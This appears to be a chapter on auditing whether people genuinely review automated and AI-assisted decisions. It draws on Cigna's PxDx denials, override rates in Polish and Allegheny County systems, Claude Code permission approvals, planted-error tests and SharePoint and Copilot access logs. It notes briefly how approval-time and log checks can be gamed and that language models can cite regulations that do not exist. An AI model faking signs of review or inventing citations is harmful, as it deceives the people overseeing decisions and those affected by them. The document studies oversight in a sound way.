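The best-known approval time in a dispute over automated decisions is 1.2 seconds. Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether it covers a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If it doesn't, a Cigna doctor can deny payment. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), six patients alleged that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They took the figure from a 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. They also alleged that the doctors signed off denials in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening patients' files.

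If the doctors worked in batches, the 1.2 seconds must be an average. A doctor who opens a list of 1,000 claims, spends 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) on it and denies them all with one click has averaged 1.2 seconds a claim, but may not have spent 1.2 seconds on any of them. The doctor might have used the 20 minutes to confirm that the policy excludes a particular test for a particular diagnosis, and then applied that conclusion to 1,000 identical claims. The average would be the same if the doctor had studied ten claims for two minutes each and never looked at the other 990.

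Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

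In 1.2 seconds, someone reading at 650 words a minute gets through 13 words. That might be enough to compare a procedure code with a diagnosis code, if the doctor already knew the policy, but not to read a patient's medical history. Such a quick review could be adequate only if nothing outside the codes could have changed the answer. In its defence, Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary, which suggests that information outside the codes sometimes could change the answer.

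Monthly totals avoid the problem with batches. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) repeats ProPublica's finding that one doctor would deny as many as 60,000 claims a month. A full-time month is about 160 hours, or 576,000 seconds, so a doctor who did nothing else could have spent at most about 10 seconds per claim on average. An inspector can do this calculation for any office, using only the number of approvals under each name and the hours that person worked.

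In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let some of the patients pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties as plan administrator and violated California's unfair competition law. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six patients from the case because Cigna said it had not used PxDx on their claims.

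The ruling lends some support to the view that a click is not a decision, but it depended on the wording of the plans. Drozd also did not find that the doctors took 1.2 seconds, because at that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a plausible legal claim.

The evidence that could settle the timing may now exist. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The most useful records would be logs showing when each doctor opened a batch, how many claims it contained, and whether the doctor looked at any of them individually. The two sides proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that arguments on that request run into March 2027.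 A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Time limits that researchers have tested

Researchers who study exams and surveys have a similar problem, since some people click through the questions without reading them. In exams this is called rapid guessing, and it is easier to study than rubber-stamping because exam questions have right answers. If people who answer within three seconds are right about as often as they would be by chance, they were probably guessing.

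Accuracy can also be used to estimate how many of the flagged answers were real attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each question has four options, so guesses are right 25% of the time, and that real attempts are right 70% of the time. A time limit flags 1,000 answers, and 34% of them are right. If a share *s* of the flagged answers were real attempts, then 25% + *s* × 45% = 34%, so *s* is 20%, or 200 answers. If there were 19,000 other answers, all real attempts, the false-positive rate (the share of real attempts that were flagged) would be only about 1%, even though 20% of the flags were wrong.

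Kong, Wise and Bhola (2007), in *Setting the Response Time Threshold Parameter to Differentiate Solution Behavior From Rapid-Guessing Behavior*, compared four ways of choosing the time limit below which an answer counts as a rapid guess. One used the same limit for every question, and another took account of how much reading each question required. The four gave very similar results. But exam questions are mostly short, so these results give little reason to use a single limit for files that range from one page to forty.

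Surveys have no right answers, so researchers compare speed with other signs of carelessness, such as contradictory replies. Huang, Curran and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting and Deterring Insufficient Effort Responding to Surveys*, used a limit of two seconds per question, which began as an educated guess. In their tests on undergraduates, response time rarely flagged careful people (high specificity) but missed a fair number of careless ones (moderate sensitivity). An inspector checking approval times should expect something similar, because a caseworker can spend a long time on a case without paying attention to it.

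Neither the two-second limit nor the simple test of accuracy can be carried over to an office. A student who guesses does no better than chance, but a caseworker who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions is as accurate as the system, which may be very accurate. The inspector therefore needs cases in which the AI is wrong, such as the deliberately flawed ones that some regulators and researchers recommend planting. If caseworkers caught 2% of planted errors when they decided faster than the minimum reading time, and 55% when they took longer, that would validate the minimum reading time as a limit for that office.

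### Speed or pattern?

An inspector can judge a reviewer by their speed, or by whether they spend more time on longer or harder files. Imagine two caseworkers at the benefits office. Asha reads every file at 400 words a minute. Ben leaves every file on his screen for two minutes and then approves the refusal.

| File length | Minimum at 650 words a minute | Asha's time | Ben's time |
|---|---|---|---|
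| 200 words | 0:18 | 0:30 | 2:00 |
| 1,000 words | 1:32 | 2:30 | 2:00 |
| 4,000 words | 6:09 | 10:00 | 2:00 |

A rule that flags every approval under a minute would flag Asha on the short file and never flag Ben. The minimum reading time is fairer because it never flags Asha and does flag Ben on the long file, but it misses him on the other two. Ben's times across all three files show that he isn't reviewing them, because he takes exactly as long over 4,000 words as over 200.

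The pattern of approval times across files of different lengths is the stronger evidence about how a person usually works. It is useful for both quick experts and slow beginners, so the inspector does not need to know how fast the person reads. It is also harder to fake. Someone who knows that managers look at approval times might wait a little before clicking, but few people would think to wait in proportion to the length of the file. A program that clicked for them could easily add such delays.

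But finding the pattern takes dozens of cases per reviewer, and it can't show for certain whether any one of them was reviewed. If an applicant challenges a particular refusal, knowing that the caseworker's times usually rise with file length is little help. A 4,000-word file approved in two minutes is much better evidence. The absolute minimum is therefore the stronger test for a single case, provided the time falls well below it. A time 10% under the minimum may only mean that the caseworker reads unusually fast.

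Length is also an imperfect guide to how much thought a case needs. If an applicant's savings are over the limit, a caseworker may find the bank balance on page one of a 40-page file and have no reason to read the rest. A caseworker can therefore judge such cases well and spend no longer on long files than on short ones. Difficulty is a better guide where the inspector can measure it. For example, the inspector could compare the time spent on files in which the payslips agree with the application and files in which they conflict. A caseworker who reads the evidence should usually take longer when it conflicts, but one who looks only at the AI's recommendation has no reason to, unless the AI mentions the conflict.

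To measure either pattern, the inspector should group the files by length or difficulty and compare the median time in each group. An ordinary correlation would have the same problem as the Utah study, where a few very long times could outweigh the rest.

### Innocent reasons for short and long times

A time below the minimum shows that the reviewer did not read the whole file between opening it and approving it. They may still have considered the case properly. Common explanations include:

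- **Earlier reading.** The caseworker read the file on Monday, waited for a missing payslip and approved the refusal on Thursday in ten seconds. The inspector should add up every session in which the caseworker had the file open, and ask about printed copies.
- **Meetings.** A team discussed the case for half an hour and one member then recorded the outcome. The calendar or the minutes may confirm it.
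- **Repeated facts.** Four members of a household applied with the same evidence, so the caseworker needed to read it only once. The first approval should then be much slower than the other three.
- **One decisive fact.** A single document settled the case, and the stated reason should identify it.
- **A second screen.** The caseworker read the evidence in one program and clicked "approve" in another, which recorded only the click.

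Whether the caseworker opened the attached evidence at all is a separate question, which access logs can answer more directly.

When a system records only the moment of approval, the inspector can look at the gaps between approvals. In Louisville, Kentucky, the judge who approved a warrant to raid the home of Breonna Taylor, where police killed her in 2020, reportedly signed five such warrants in 12 minutes. That leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, unless the judge had read some of them beforehand. A reviewer who reads all morning and signs everything before lunch will also produce a burst of approvals, so the inspector should check what the reviewer was doing before the burst.

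An approval can also take a long time for innocent reasons other than reading, such as a phone call, a slow computer or a lunch break. Some systems log scrolling or typing, which can help distinguish reading from these delays. But such detailed monitoring of staff is intrusive, and a person can read a short page without touching the mouse.

A fast approval is much stronger evidence of a nominal sign-off once innocent causes are ruled out. In the invented example from the first section, 60% of nominal sign-offs and 10% of genuine decisions took less than a minute, so a fast approval had a 60% chance of being nominal. Suppose the inspector replaces the one-minute rule with a minimum reading time for each file, counts time from earlier sessions, and excludes cases that a team had discussed. If the new test still flags 60% of nominal sign-offs but only 2% of genuine decisions, the likelihood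 ratio rises from 6 to 30. Among the 1,000 refusals, the inspector would flag 120 nominal sign-offs and 16 genuine decisions, so a flagged refusal would have an 88% chance of being nominal.

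## What do uniform reasons and rare disagreement show?

An applicant can't tell from a refusal letter whether 300 other people received the same one. An inspector who can read all of an office's decisions can check this, and can count how often caseworkers disagreed with the AI. Identical reasons and rare disagreement look like rubber-stamping, but they also occur in offices where people consider every case.

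### Measuring repetition

Software can measure how much wording two texts share by splitting each into overlapping runs of, say, three words. One common measure is called Jaccard similarity:

similarity = number of runs found in both texts ÷ number of different runs found in either text

A score of 1 means that the texts contain exactly the same runs, and 0 means that they share none. Suppose the benefits office sends these refusals:

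- **A:** "We refused your claim because your savings are over the limit."
- **B:** "We refused your claim because your income is over the limit."
- **C:** "Your application was unsuccessful, as you hold more in savings than the rules allow."

A and B contain nine runs each and share six. Together they have 12 different runs, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. A and C share no runs and score 0, even though they give the same reason and A and B give different ones. The measure is good at finding copied wording, but it can completely miss a reason that is repeated in different words.

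Copied wording also predates chatbots like ChatGPT, as the boilerplate in Utah's police affidavits shows. A benefits office has good reasons to reuse wording, since lawyers may have checked it and people in the same position should get the same answer.

Sometimes people repeat a stock reason because a form leaves them no alternative. The Polish job centres in the first section used a computerised questionnaire to assign people to one of three "profiles". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, describe a question about what made it difficult for the person to take up work. None of the 22 available answers covered homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up repeatedly. One counsellor said that for a homeless person she ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack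 of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was personal hygiene.

This counsellor had listened to the person, formed her own, possibly unfair, view of the problem and then looked for the box closest to it. An inspector who saw only the completed questionnaires would have found the same stock answers repeatedly.

Uniform reasons are more suspicious when a decision calls for individual judgment. If 300 people have savings over the limit, a careful office would send 300 identical letters. Suppose instead that the office stopped 300 people's payments for missing an appointment, and they had given different excuses, such as a hospital stay, a funeral or a cancelled bus. If all 300 letters read "you did not show good reason" and none mentions the excuse, the inspector has grounds to ask whether anyone considered it. A caseworker could still have weighed each excuse and then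 used the standard sentence, so the inspector would need to check the case notes before concluding that nobody did.

### Different words, same reasons

Before chatbots, writing an explanation that discussed an applicant's circumstances took time, so a tailored letter was reasonable evidence that someone had looked at those circumstances. An AI can now mention each applicant's job and rent, and phrase every refusal differently, in almost no time. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's explanations in the "DEI Rationale" column all justified the same label but differed from grant to grant, so a search for duplicate text might have found very little.

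Research on AI-written software suggests that AI output can vary in wording and still be very similar in substance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs that nine language models wrote. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. The rate differed only marginally between models, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. The paper also cites a finding that models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. This is only indirect evidence about refusal letters, but switching between AI systems may vary an office's wording more than its reasoning.

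An inspector can look past the wording by reducing each letter to the rule applied, the facts relied on and any answer to the applicant's arguments. IdeaLens, the detector in the section on AI-written text, works from outlines for a similar reason. Suppose 1,000 differently worded letters reduce to four sets of reasons. That may be proper if the office has only four common grounds for refusal, so the inspector should check whether applicants with different relevant facts received different reasons.

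Comparing the reasons with the files is much better at exposing a bad process than at confirming a good one, because when the reasons fit, either the caseworker or the AI may have read the files. If a letter refuses someone for failing to provide proof of address, but the file contains a valid tenancy agreement, both the AI and the caseworker probably missed it. Uniform text is therefore most useful for choosing which files to open.

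### When no overrides are too few

Suppose a caseworker has approved 200 of the AI's recommendations and changed none. The AI may have been right every time, or the caseworker may not have been checking the recommendations. An inspector can't tell which from the override rate alone, but can if they also know roughly how often the AI is wrong.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that the AI gets wrong, and *c* the share of those errors that a genuine reviewer would catch. The chance that the reviewer overrides any given recommendation is *e* × *c*, so the chance of no override is 1 − *ec*. If the cases are independent, the chance of no overrides in *n* cases is:

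(1 − *ec*)ⁿ

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and a genuine reviewer catches 60% of its errors, *ec* is 3%. The reviewer would have about a 54% chance of approving all of 20 cases (0.97²⁰), but only a 0.2% chance of approving all of 200 (0.97²⁰⁰). Approving 200 cases in a row is therefore very hard to reconcile with that standard of review, although approving 20 in a row is unremarkable.

The result depends heavily on how good the AI is. The table keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 60%.

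| AI's error rate | No overrides in 20 cases | No overrides in 200 cases | No overrides in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 89% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% | 55% |

If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides every error and nothing else still has about a 37% chance of approving 1,000 cases in a month without an override. Rare disagreement will therefore become weaker evidence as AI systems improve.

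The formula also ignores the fact that genuine reviewers sometimes override correct recommendations. If they did so 1% of the time, the chance of no overrides in 20 cases would fall from 54% to about 45%, which makes a long run of approvals more suspicious. The formula doesn't account for clustered errors either, which can make such a run less suspicious. If most of the AI's mistakes came from a faulty data feed that affected another team's cases, this caseworker may have had none to catch.

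Third, some reviewers look at every case but are bad at spotting errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a caseworker catches only 10% of its mistakes, there is about a 37% chance of no overrides in 200 cases. A run of 200 approvals is therefore strong evidence that the caseworker doesn't catch 60% of errors, but only weak evidence that the caseworker doesn't read the files, since someone who reads them and usually trusts the AI could produce the same run.

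The inspector also has to estimate *e*. The most reliable way is to have experienced people decide a random sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the AI's answers. Having another AI do this would be cheaper, but if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes, the comparison will miss many of them and the estimate will be too low.

### Why Polish counsellors rarely disagreed

A low override rate can be hard to interpret, as it is for the Polish job centres. A person's profile mattered there, because the roughly one-third of people in the third profile lost access to most support. But counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to early ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

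The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. Suppose a counsellor profiled that many, the algorithm was wrong 5% of the time, and the counsellor caught 60% of its errors. The chance of never changing a profile would then be less than 0.1%. Those error and catch rates are invented, and some counsellors may have profiled far fewer people. Even so, it would be surprising if half of all counsellors were reviewing carefully and had never come across a mistake.

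A very accurate algorithm could explain the rare disagreement, but this one had serious flaws. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of analysis. Nobody can calculate its exact error rate, because there was no agreed way to establish a person's correct profile.

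Disagreeing also took more effort than agreeing. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software warned that it registered every change. The ministry could check those changes, while a counsellor who accepted the profile did not have to explain anything. Counsellors also had little time, as the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or perhaps 20 seconds for each question asked.

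These pressures may help explain why Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm despite being critical of it. *How Context Matters*, which also examines the Polish system, traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An inspector should therefore hesitate to blame individual counsellors for a low override rate that their whole office shares.

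Counsellors could also influence the outcome less visibly, through the answers they entered. The software filled in eight of the 24, and counsellors entered the rest. They had to decide, for example, whether someone who would move abroad only for a good salary counted as "ready" to move. Some counsellors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated score. A counsellor who chose answers to produce a particular profile would have had no reason to override it, so the log would have recorded agreement with the algorithm.

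The 0.58% figure is therefore good evidence that counsellors seldom corrected the algorithm openly, but much weaker evidence that they seldom used their own judgment. An inspector could look for hidden influence by checking whether staff changed their answers after seeing the result. An office could also require reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the algorithm, so that the two take similar effort.

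### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to compare how staff acted when an algorithm was wrong and when it was right. Call workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by using government records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labels some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", but a call worker can decline to investigate them if a supervisor approves.

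The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. For example, database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too high and others too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores call workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown for 11,802 reports.

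| Cases | Share that call workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Cases labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, which should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a displayed score of 11–15 | About 30% |

Among cases with similar middling displayed scores, call workers were about twice as likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low. If they had followed the score blindly, they would have investigated these cases at similar rates. They must have been responding to something else, such as the phone call or the original records, which they still had.

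Later outcomes suggest that their suspicions were often sound. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11–15, the county offered services in more than half of those whose scores were too low, but in only 15% of the others.

The call workers also took the tool into account. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for its "mandatory" label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while their overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. They were less successful when a score was too high, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the very highest scores.

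This study is among the best evidence that people can genuinely review an algorithm's output at work, but the result may not hold everywhere. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they saw only a score, with no explanation that might have persuaded them. The study also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction, and the study provides less evidence about whether call workers noticed that.

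An inspector can get much better evidence of review by comparing a caseworker's override rates for wrong and correct recommendations than by looking at the overall override rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. One caseworker overrides 30 of the wrong ones and no others, while a colleague overrides 30 of the 1,000 at random. Both override 3% of the recommendations, but the colleague would be expected to catch only one or two of the mistakes.

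The inspector should also calculate these rates separately for each outcome, since employers who read only the top-ranked candidates could reject enough of them to have a respectable overall override rate without ever advancing anyone ranked near the bottom.

### Bad overrides are still human decisions

People can also exercise judgment and make things worse. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied caseworkers at Sweden's public employment service, who decide which jobseekers get extra help and which search for work on their own. An algorithm recommends help for people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Jobseekers booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so differences in caseworkers' results were unlikely to come from differences in their clients.

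The better caseworkers are at identifying who needs help, the more often the people they leave to search alone should find jobs. That group's employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm on this measure.

Rambjer found that poor predictions probably don't explain the whole result, and that some caseworkers may have had different aims from those the algorithm was designed to serve. Acting on those aims would still count as human judgment. An inspector trying to find out who decided should therefore count a considered override as the caseworker's decision, even if the AI's recommendation was better. Whether the office should allow such overrides is a separate question.

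### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who supervise AI agents may face dozens of approvals in one sitting. In Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

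A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree with it. But plans leave more room for differences of preference than commands do, and the two rejection rates can't show how carefully people read individual commands.

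Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

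The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An inspector who tests caseworkers first thing in the morning might therefore overestimate how well they catch errors later in the day.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% shouldn't be applied to caseworkers, but it does show that people can miss most serious errors even in a test where they have to approve each action.

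An approval rate also leaves out decisions that never reached a reviewer. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Similarly, the benefits office might have a setting that approves simple refusals automatically. The inspector should compare the number of decisions with the number of approval entries before calculating any rate.

### Errors that survive approval

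If an obvious mistake gets through review, the inspector can learn something about that particular case. For example, a language model may cite a court ruling or regulation that does not exist, which a reviewer can usually discover by looking it up. Whether a reference exists is also much less open to argument than whether a claimant's excuse was reasonable.

If a refusal letter relies on a regulation that does not exist, the caseworker who approved it almost certainly did not look up the regulation. But they may have read the application, correctly concluded that the claimant's savings were too high, and trusted the AI to supply the reference. An error is stronger evidence that the caseworker did not make the decision if the refusal depended on it. If the letter says that a bank statement shows £20,000 and the statement shows £2,000, it is hard to see how anyone who compared the two could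 have approved the refusal.

Even then, the caseworker may have looked at the evidence and still deferred to the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite contradicting information. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians checked MRI scans for torn knee ligaments. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias.

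One surviving error is weak evidence about how a caseworker usually works. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors misses 40%, while someone who never looks misses all of them, so the likelihood ratio in favor of never looking is 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If the AI made five independent errors in a caseworker's files and all five survived, the ratio would be about 98, because that reviewer would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵).

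That calculation works only if the inspector also counts the errors the caseworker caught. Complaints and appeals reveal errors that got through, but one the caseworker corrected before sending the letter may appear only in the override log or version history. If the caseworker had caught 20 other errors, the five that got through would look much less suspicious.

### Planting errors

Inspectors can plant mistakes deliberately rather than wait for the AI to make them. For example, they could insert a fictional application that meets every condition, attach a recommendation to refuse it, and see whether the caseworker objects. The ICO's "mystery shopping" exercises, mentioned earlier, work on this principle.

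Planted errors are efficient because the inspector already knows that every planted recommendation is wrong. In the earlier formula, *e* becomes 100%, and the chance that a reviewer misses all *m* planted errors is:

(1 − *c*)ᵐ

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors has about a 1% chance of missing five in a row. If the AI errs in 5% of ordinary cases, the inspector would need around 150 of them without an override to get equally strong evidence.

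The test should include mistakes in both directions. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad recommendation, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A caseworker might carefully check every recommendation to pay a claim but accept recommended refusals without checking them, or the reverse.

It is harder to make planted errors realistic. A person inventing a mistake may choose something conspicuous, such as an applicant born in 1890, while the AI's real mistakes tend to look plausible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a measure that can reveal this problem:

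ρ = share of the AI's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses

If ρ is 1, the reviewer is equally good at catching planted errors and the AI's own. Suppose caseworkers miss 30% of planted errors but 75% of the AI's own, which makes ρ 2.5. Someone who looked only at the planted errors would conclude that caseworkers catch 70% of mistakes, when they catch only 25% of the ones that affect claimants.

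To calculate ρ, the inspector has to find a sample of the AI's real errors by having people recheck cases independently. The inspector could then use some of those errors as the next set of planted ones, after changing names and other identifying details. Refusals overturned on appeal are another source, although they leave out mistakes that claimants never noticed or didn't have the energy to challenge.

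Planted errors must not affect real people. The simplest solution is to use fictional applicants. If an inspector alters a recommendation in a real case, someone must intercept the decision before the office acts on it. The tests should also continue over time, because caseworkers may read more carefully only while they know an inspector is visiting.

Even a good test only measures how caseworkers behave during the test. Missing all five planted errors in June is strong evidence that a caseworker reviewed files poorly in June, but the same caseworker may have been less busy in March and reviewed a claim refused then more carefully. A caseworker who catches all five is clearly able to review a file, but may not have reviewed the claimant's.

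## Do unopened attachments show that nobody read the material?

The office's access log might show whether a caseworker read a particular applicant's file, which planted errors can't. Suppose an applicant attached a medical report and the log has no entry for it before the refusal. The caseworker may well have never read the report, but they could also have read a printout or relied on a colleague's summary. An entry wouldn't prove that anyone read the report, because software opens files too.

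### What an office system records

Many organisations keep their shared files in SharePoint and OneDrive, which are part of Microsoft 365. When a caseworker clicks on a file, the server sends it to their browser and logs the account, the file and the time. The log entry shows that the server delivered the file, but not whether the caseworker looked at it.

Microsoft's *Audit log activities* lists the events that the system logs.

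| What the caseworker does | Entry in the log | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file | "Accessed file" | Whether they read any of it |
| Keeps using it | An "extended" access entry, covering up to three hours | Whether they were reading or had left it open |
| Previews it | "File previewed" | Whether the preview ever appeared on their screen |
| Downloads it | "Downloaded file" | Whether, when and how often they read the copy |
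| Prints it | None of its own in the list of file events | Who read the paper copy |
| Forwards it by email | None of its own in the list of file events | Whether the recipient opened it |

Someone who prints a report usually has to open it first, so their account will have an entry, but colleagues who read the paper copy will have none. A forwarded file may leave a trace in the email system, which the inspector would have to search separately.

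The log is also a poor guide to how often or how long someone read a file. After the first "accessed" entry, the system waits five minutes before logging another for the same person and file. If a caseworker opens a report at 10:00, closes it after ten seconds and reopens it at 10:03 to read it properly, the log may show only the first visit.

### Entries that mislead

Goodwin (2024), in *What level of M365/EntraID/Azure auditing is needed to unequivocally determine user activity*, describes a company that investigated an employee whose account seemed to have accessed and previewed many files the employee should not have been able to see. After much more investigation, the company concluded that the employee had never opened any of them. The log entries came from web pages loading and from prefetching, in which a browser fetches content in case the user wants it.

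Microsoft confirms that prefetching can log a preview that nobody saw. It also warns that the difference between an "accessed" and a "previewed" entry doesn't guarantee what the user intended. For SharePoint web pages, as opposed to files, the system has one event for prefetching and another for when the user's device signals that the page was viewed. Microsoft says even that signal may be missing or untrustworthy.

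Some automatic entries are easy to exclude. For example, when software opens files to apply a rule on how long to keep them, the log often lists the user as "app@sharepoint". Automatic entries that appear under a real person's name are harder to exclude.

People can also create misleading entries on purpose. If managers announce that they will check whether caseworkers open attachments, a caseworker in a hurry can open each one and close it immediately.

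Missing entries can mislead too. The caseworker may have read a printout, looked at the report on a colleague's screen, or used a copy downloaded weeks earlier. The entry may also have expired. Microsoft keeps audit logs for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the organisation's licence and settings, so an inspector who investigates a refusal eight months later may find no entries for anyone. Before treating a gap as suspicious, the inspector should check that the log contains other entries from the same week.

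### Checking medical logs against observation

The best-studied access logs are those of hospitals and clinics, where electronic health record systems log who viewed, edited or printed any part of a patient's record. These logs can be evidence in malpractice cases. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* suggests they could help establish whether a clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later.

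In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) compared logs with direct observation of 101 visits to nine primary care doctors in California. They timed events such as check-in and the doctor's login to the examination room computer.

| Event | Average difference between observed and logged time (minutes) | Standard deviation (minutes) |
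|---|---|---|
| Check-in starts | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Check-in ends | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Doctor logs in | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Doctor logs off | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The averages are very close, but averaging partly cancels out errors in opposite directions. The standard deviations show that the time for a single visit could easily be off by a minute or two. The researchers also refined their method using the same visits, so it might do worse on new ones. An inspector could rely on these logs to compare hundreds of cases, but shouldn't give much weight to a one-minute difference in a single case.

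Yan and colleagues use the term "black holes" for steps that leave no trace in the log. On average, doctors spent 2.6 minutes in the room before they logged in, perhaps talking to the patient. The log can also overstate time on the computer, because it may include time spent examining a patient between two clicks.

*Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours* argues that access logs are a valid measure of what people do in the record system, because they are consistent with direct observation and with doctors' own reports. That seems fair for actions such as logging in. But reading a page requires no action after opening it, so a log that times every click correctly could still be weak evidence of whether anyone read the page.

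Few researchers check whether logs measure even users' actions accurately. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies and found that only eight reported validating their measures. One compared logged times with screen recordings. Others used weaker checks, such as asking doctors how long they had worked.

Rule and colleagues also found that systems use different rules to decide when a silent user has stopped working. The software company Epic counts someone as active only while the gaps between clicks or keystrokes are under five seconds. Some researchers have allowed gaps of up to five minutes. A caseworker reading a three-page report might touch the mouse only once every 90 seconds, to turn the page. Epic's rule would count almost none of those four and a half minutes as active use, while the five-minute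 rule would count all of them. An inspector given a figure for "active time" should therefore ask for the rule behind it or, preferably, the original log.

### When an AI assistant opens the file

Suppose the caseworker never opens the medical report but asks an AI assistant whether the report supports the claim. The assistant retrieves it using the caseworker's permissions and answers. An inspector might then find a log entry under the caseworker's name for a file that only the AI had opened.

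This already seems to be a problem. In *Get data on how users are accessing modifying file*, someone trying to measure how staff used SharePoint complains that many access entries appeared to come from search and services such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

The inspector can partly solve it with a second set of records. According to Microsoft, each interaction with Copilot creates its own entry, which includes:

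- the user, the time and the program they were using
- the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer
- whether it read, created or modified each item, and whether it succeeded
- the ID, name and version of any AI agent involved

If the medical report appears at the same moment in both the caseworker's account records and a Copilot entry, Copilot probably opened it. If the account opened the report when no Copilot entry lists it, the caseworker more likely opened it, although prefetching is still possible. If the report appears in neither set of records, then as far as the logs can show, neither the caseworker nor Copilot consulted it, which would be a much more serious finding than a missing entry for the caseworker alone.

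The Copilot entry identifies the prompt but doesn't contain its text, so the inspector has to retrieve the text with another tool. This is worth doing because the prompts "Summarise the evidence" and "find a reason in this report to refuse" could produce identical access entries.

These records can also end up in court. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) cites a law firm's point that if Copilot accessed files for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them.

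The agent's ID helps distinguish the AI from the person, but the entry is still recorded under the user who started the interaction. Giving every agent its own account would be clearer, because the ordinary access log would never attribute the agent's reading to a caseworker. The office would still need to record who asked the agent to open the file.

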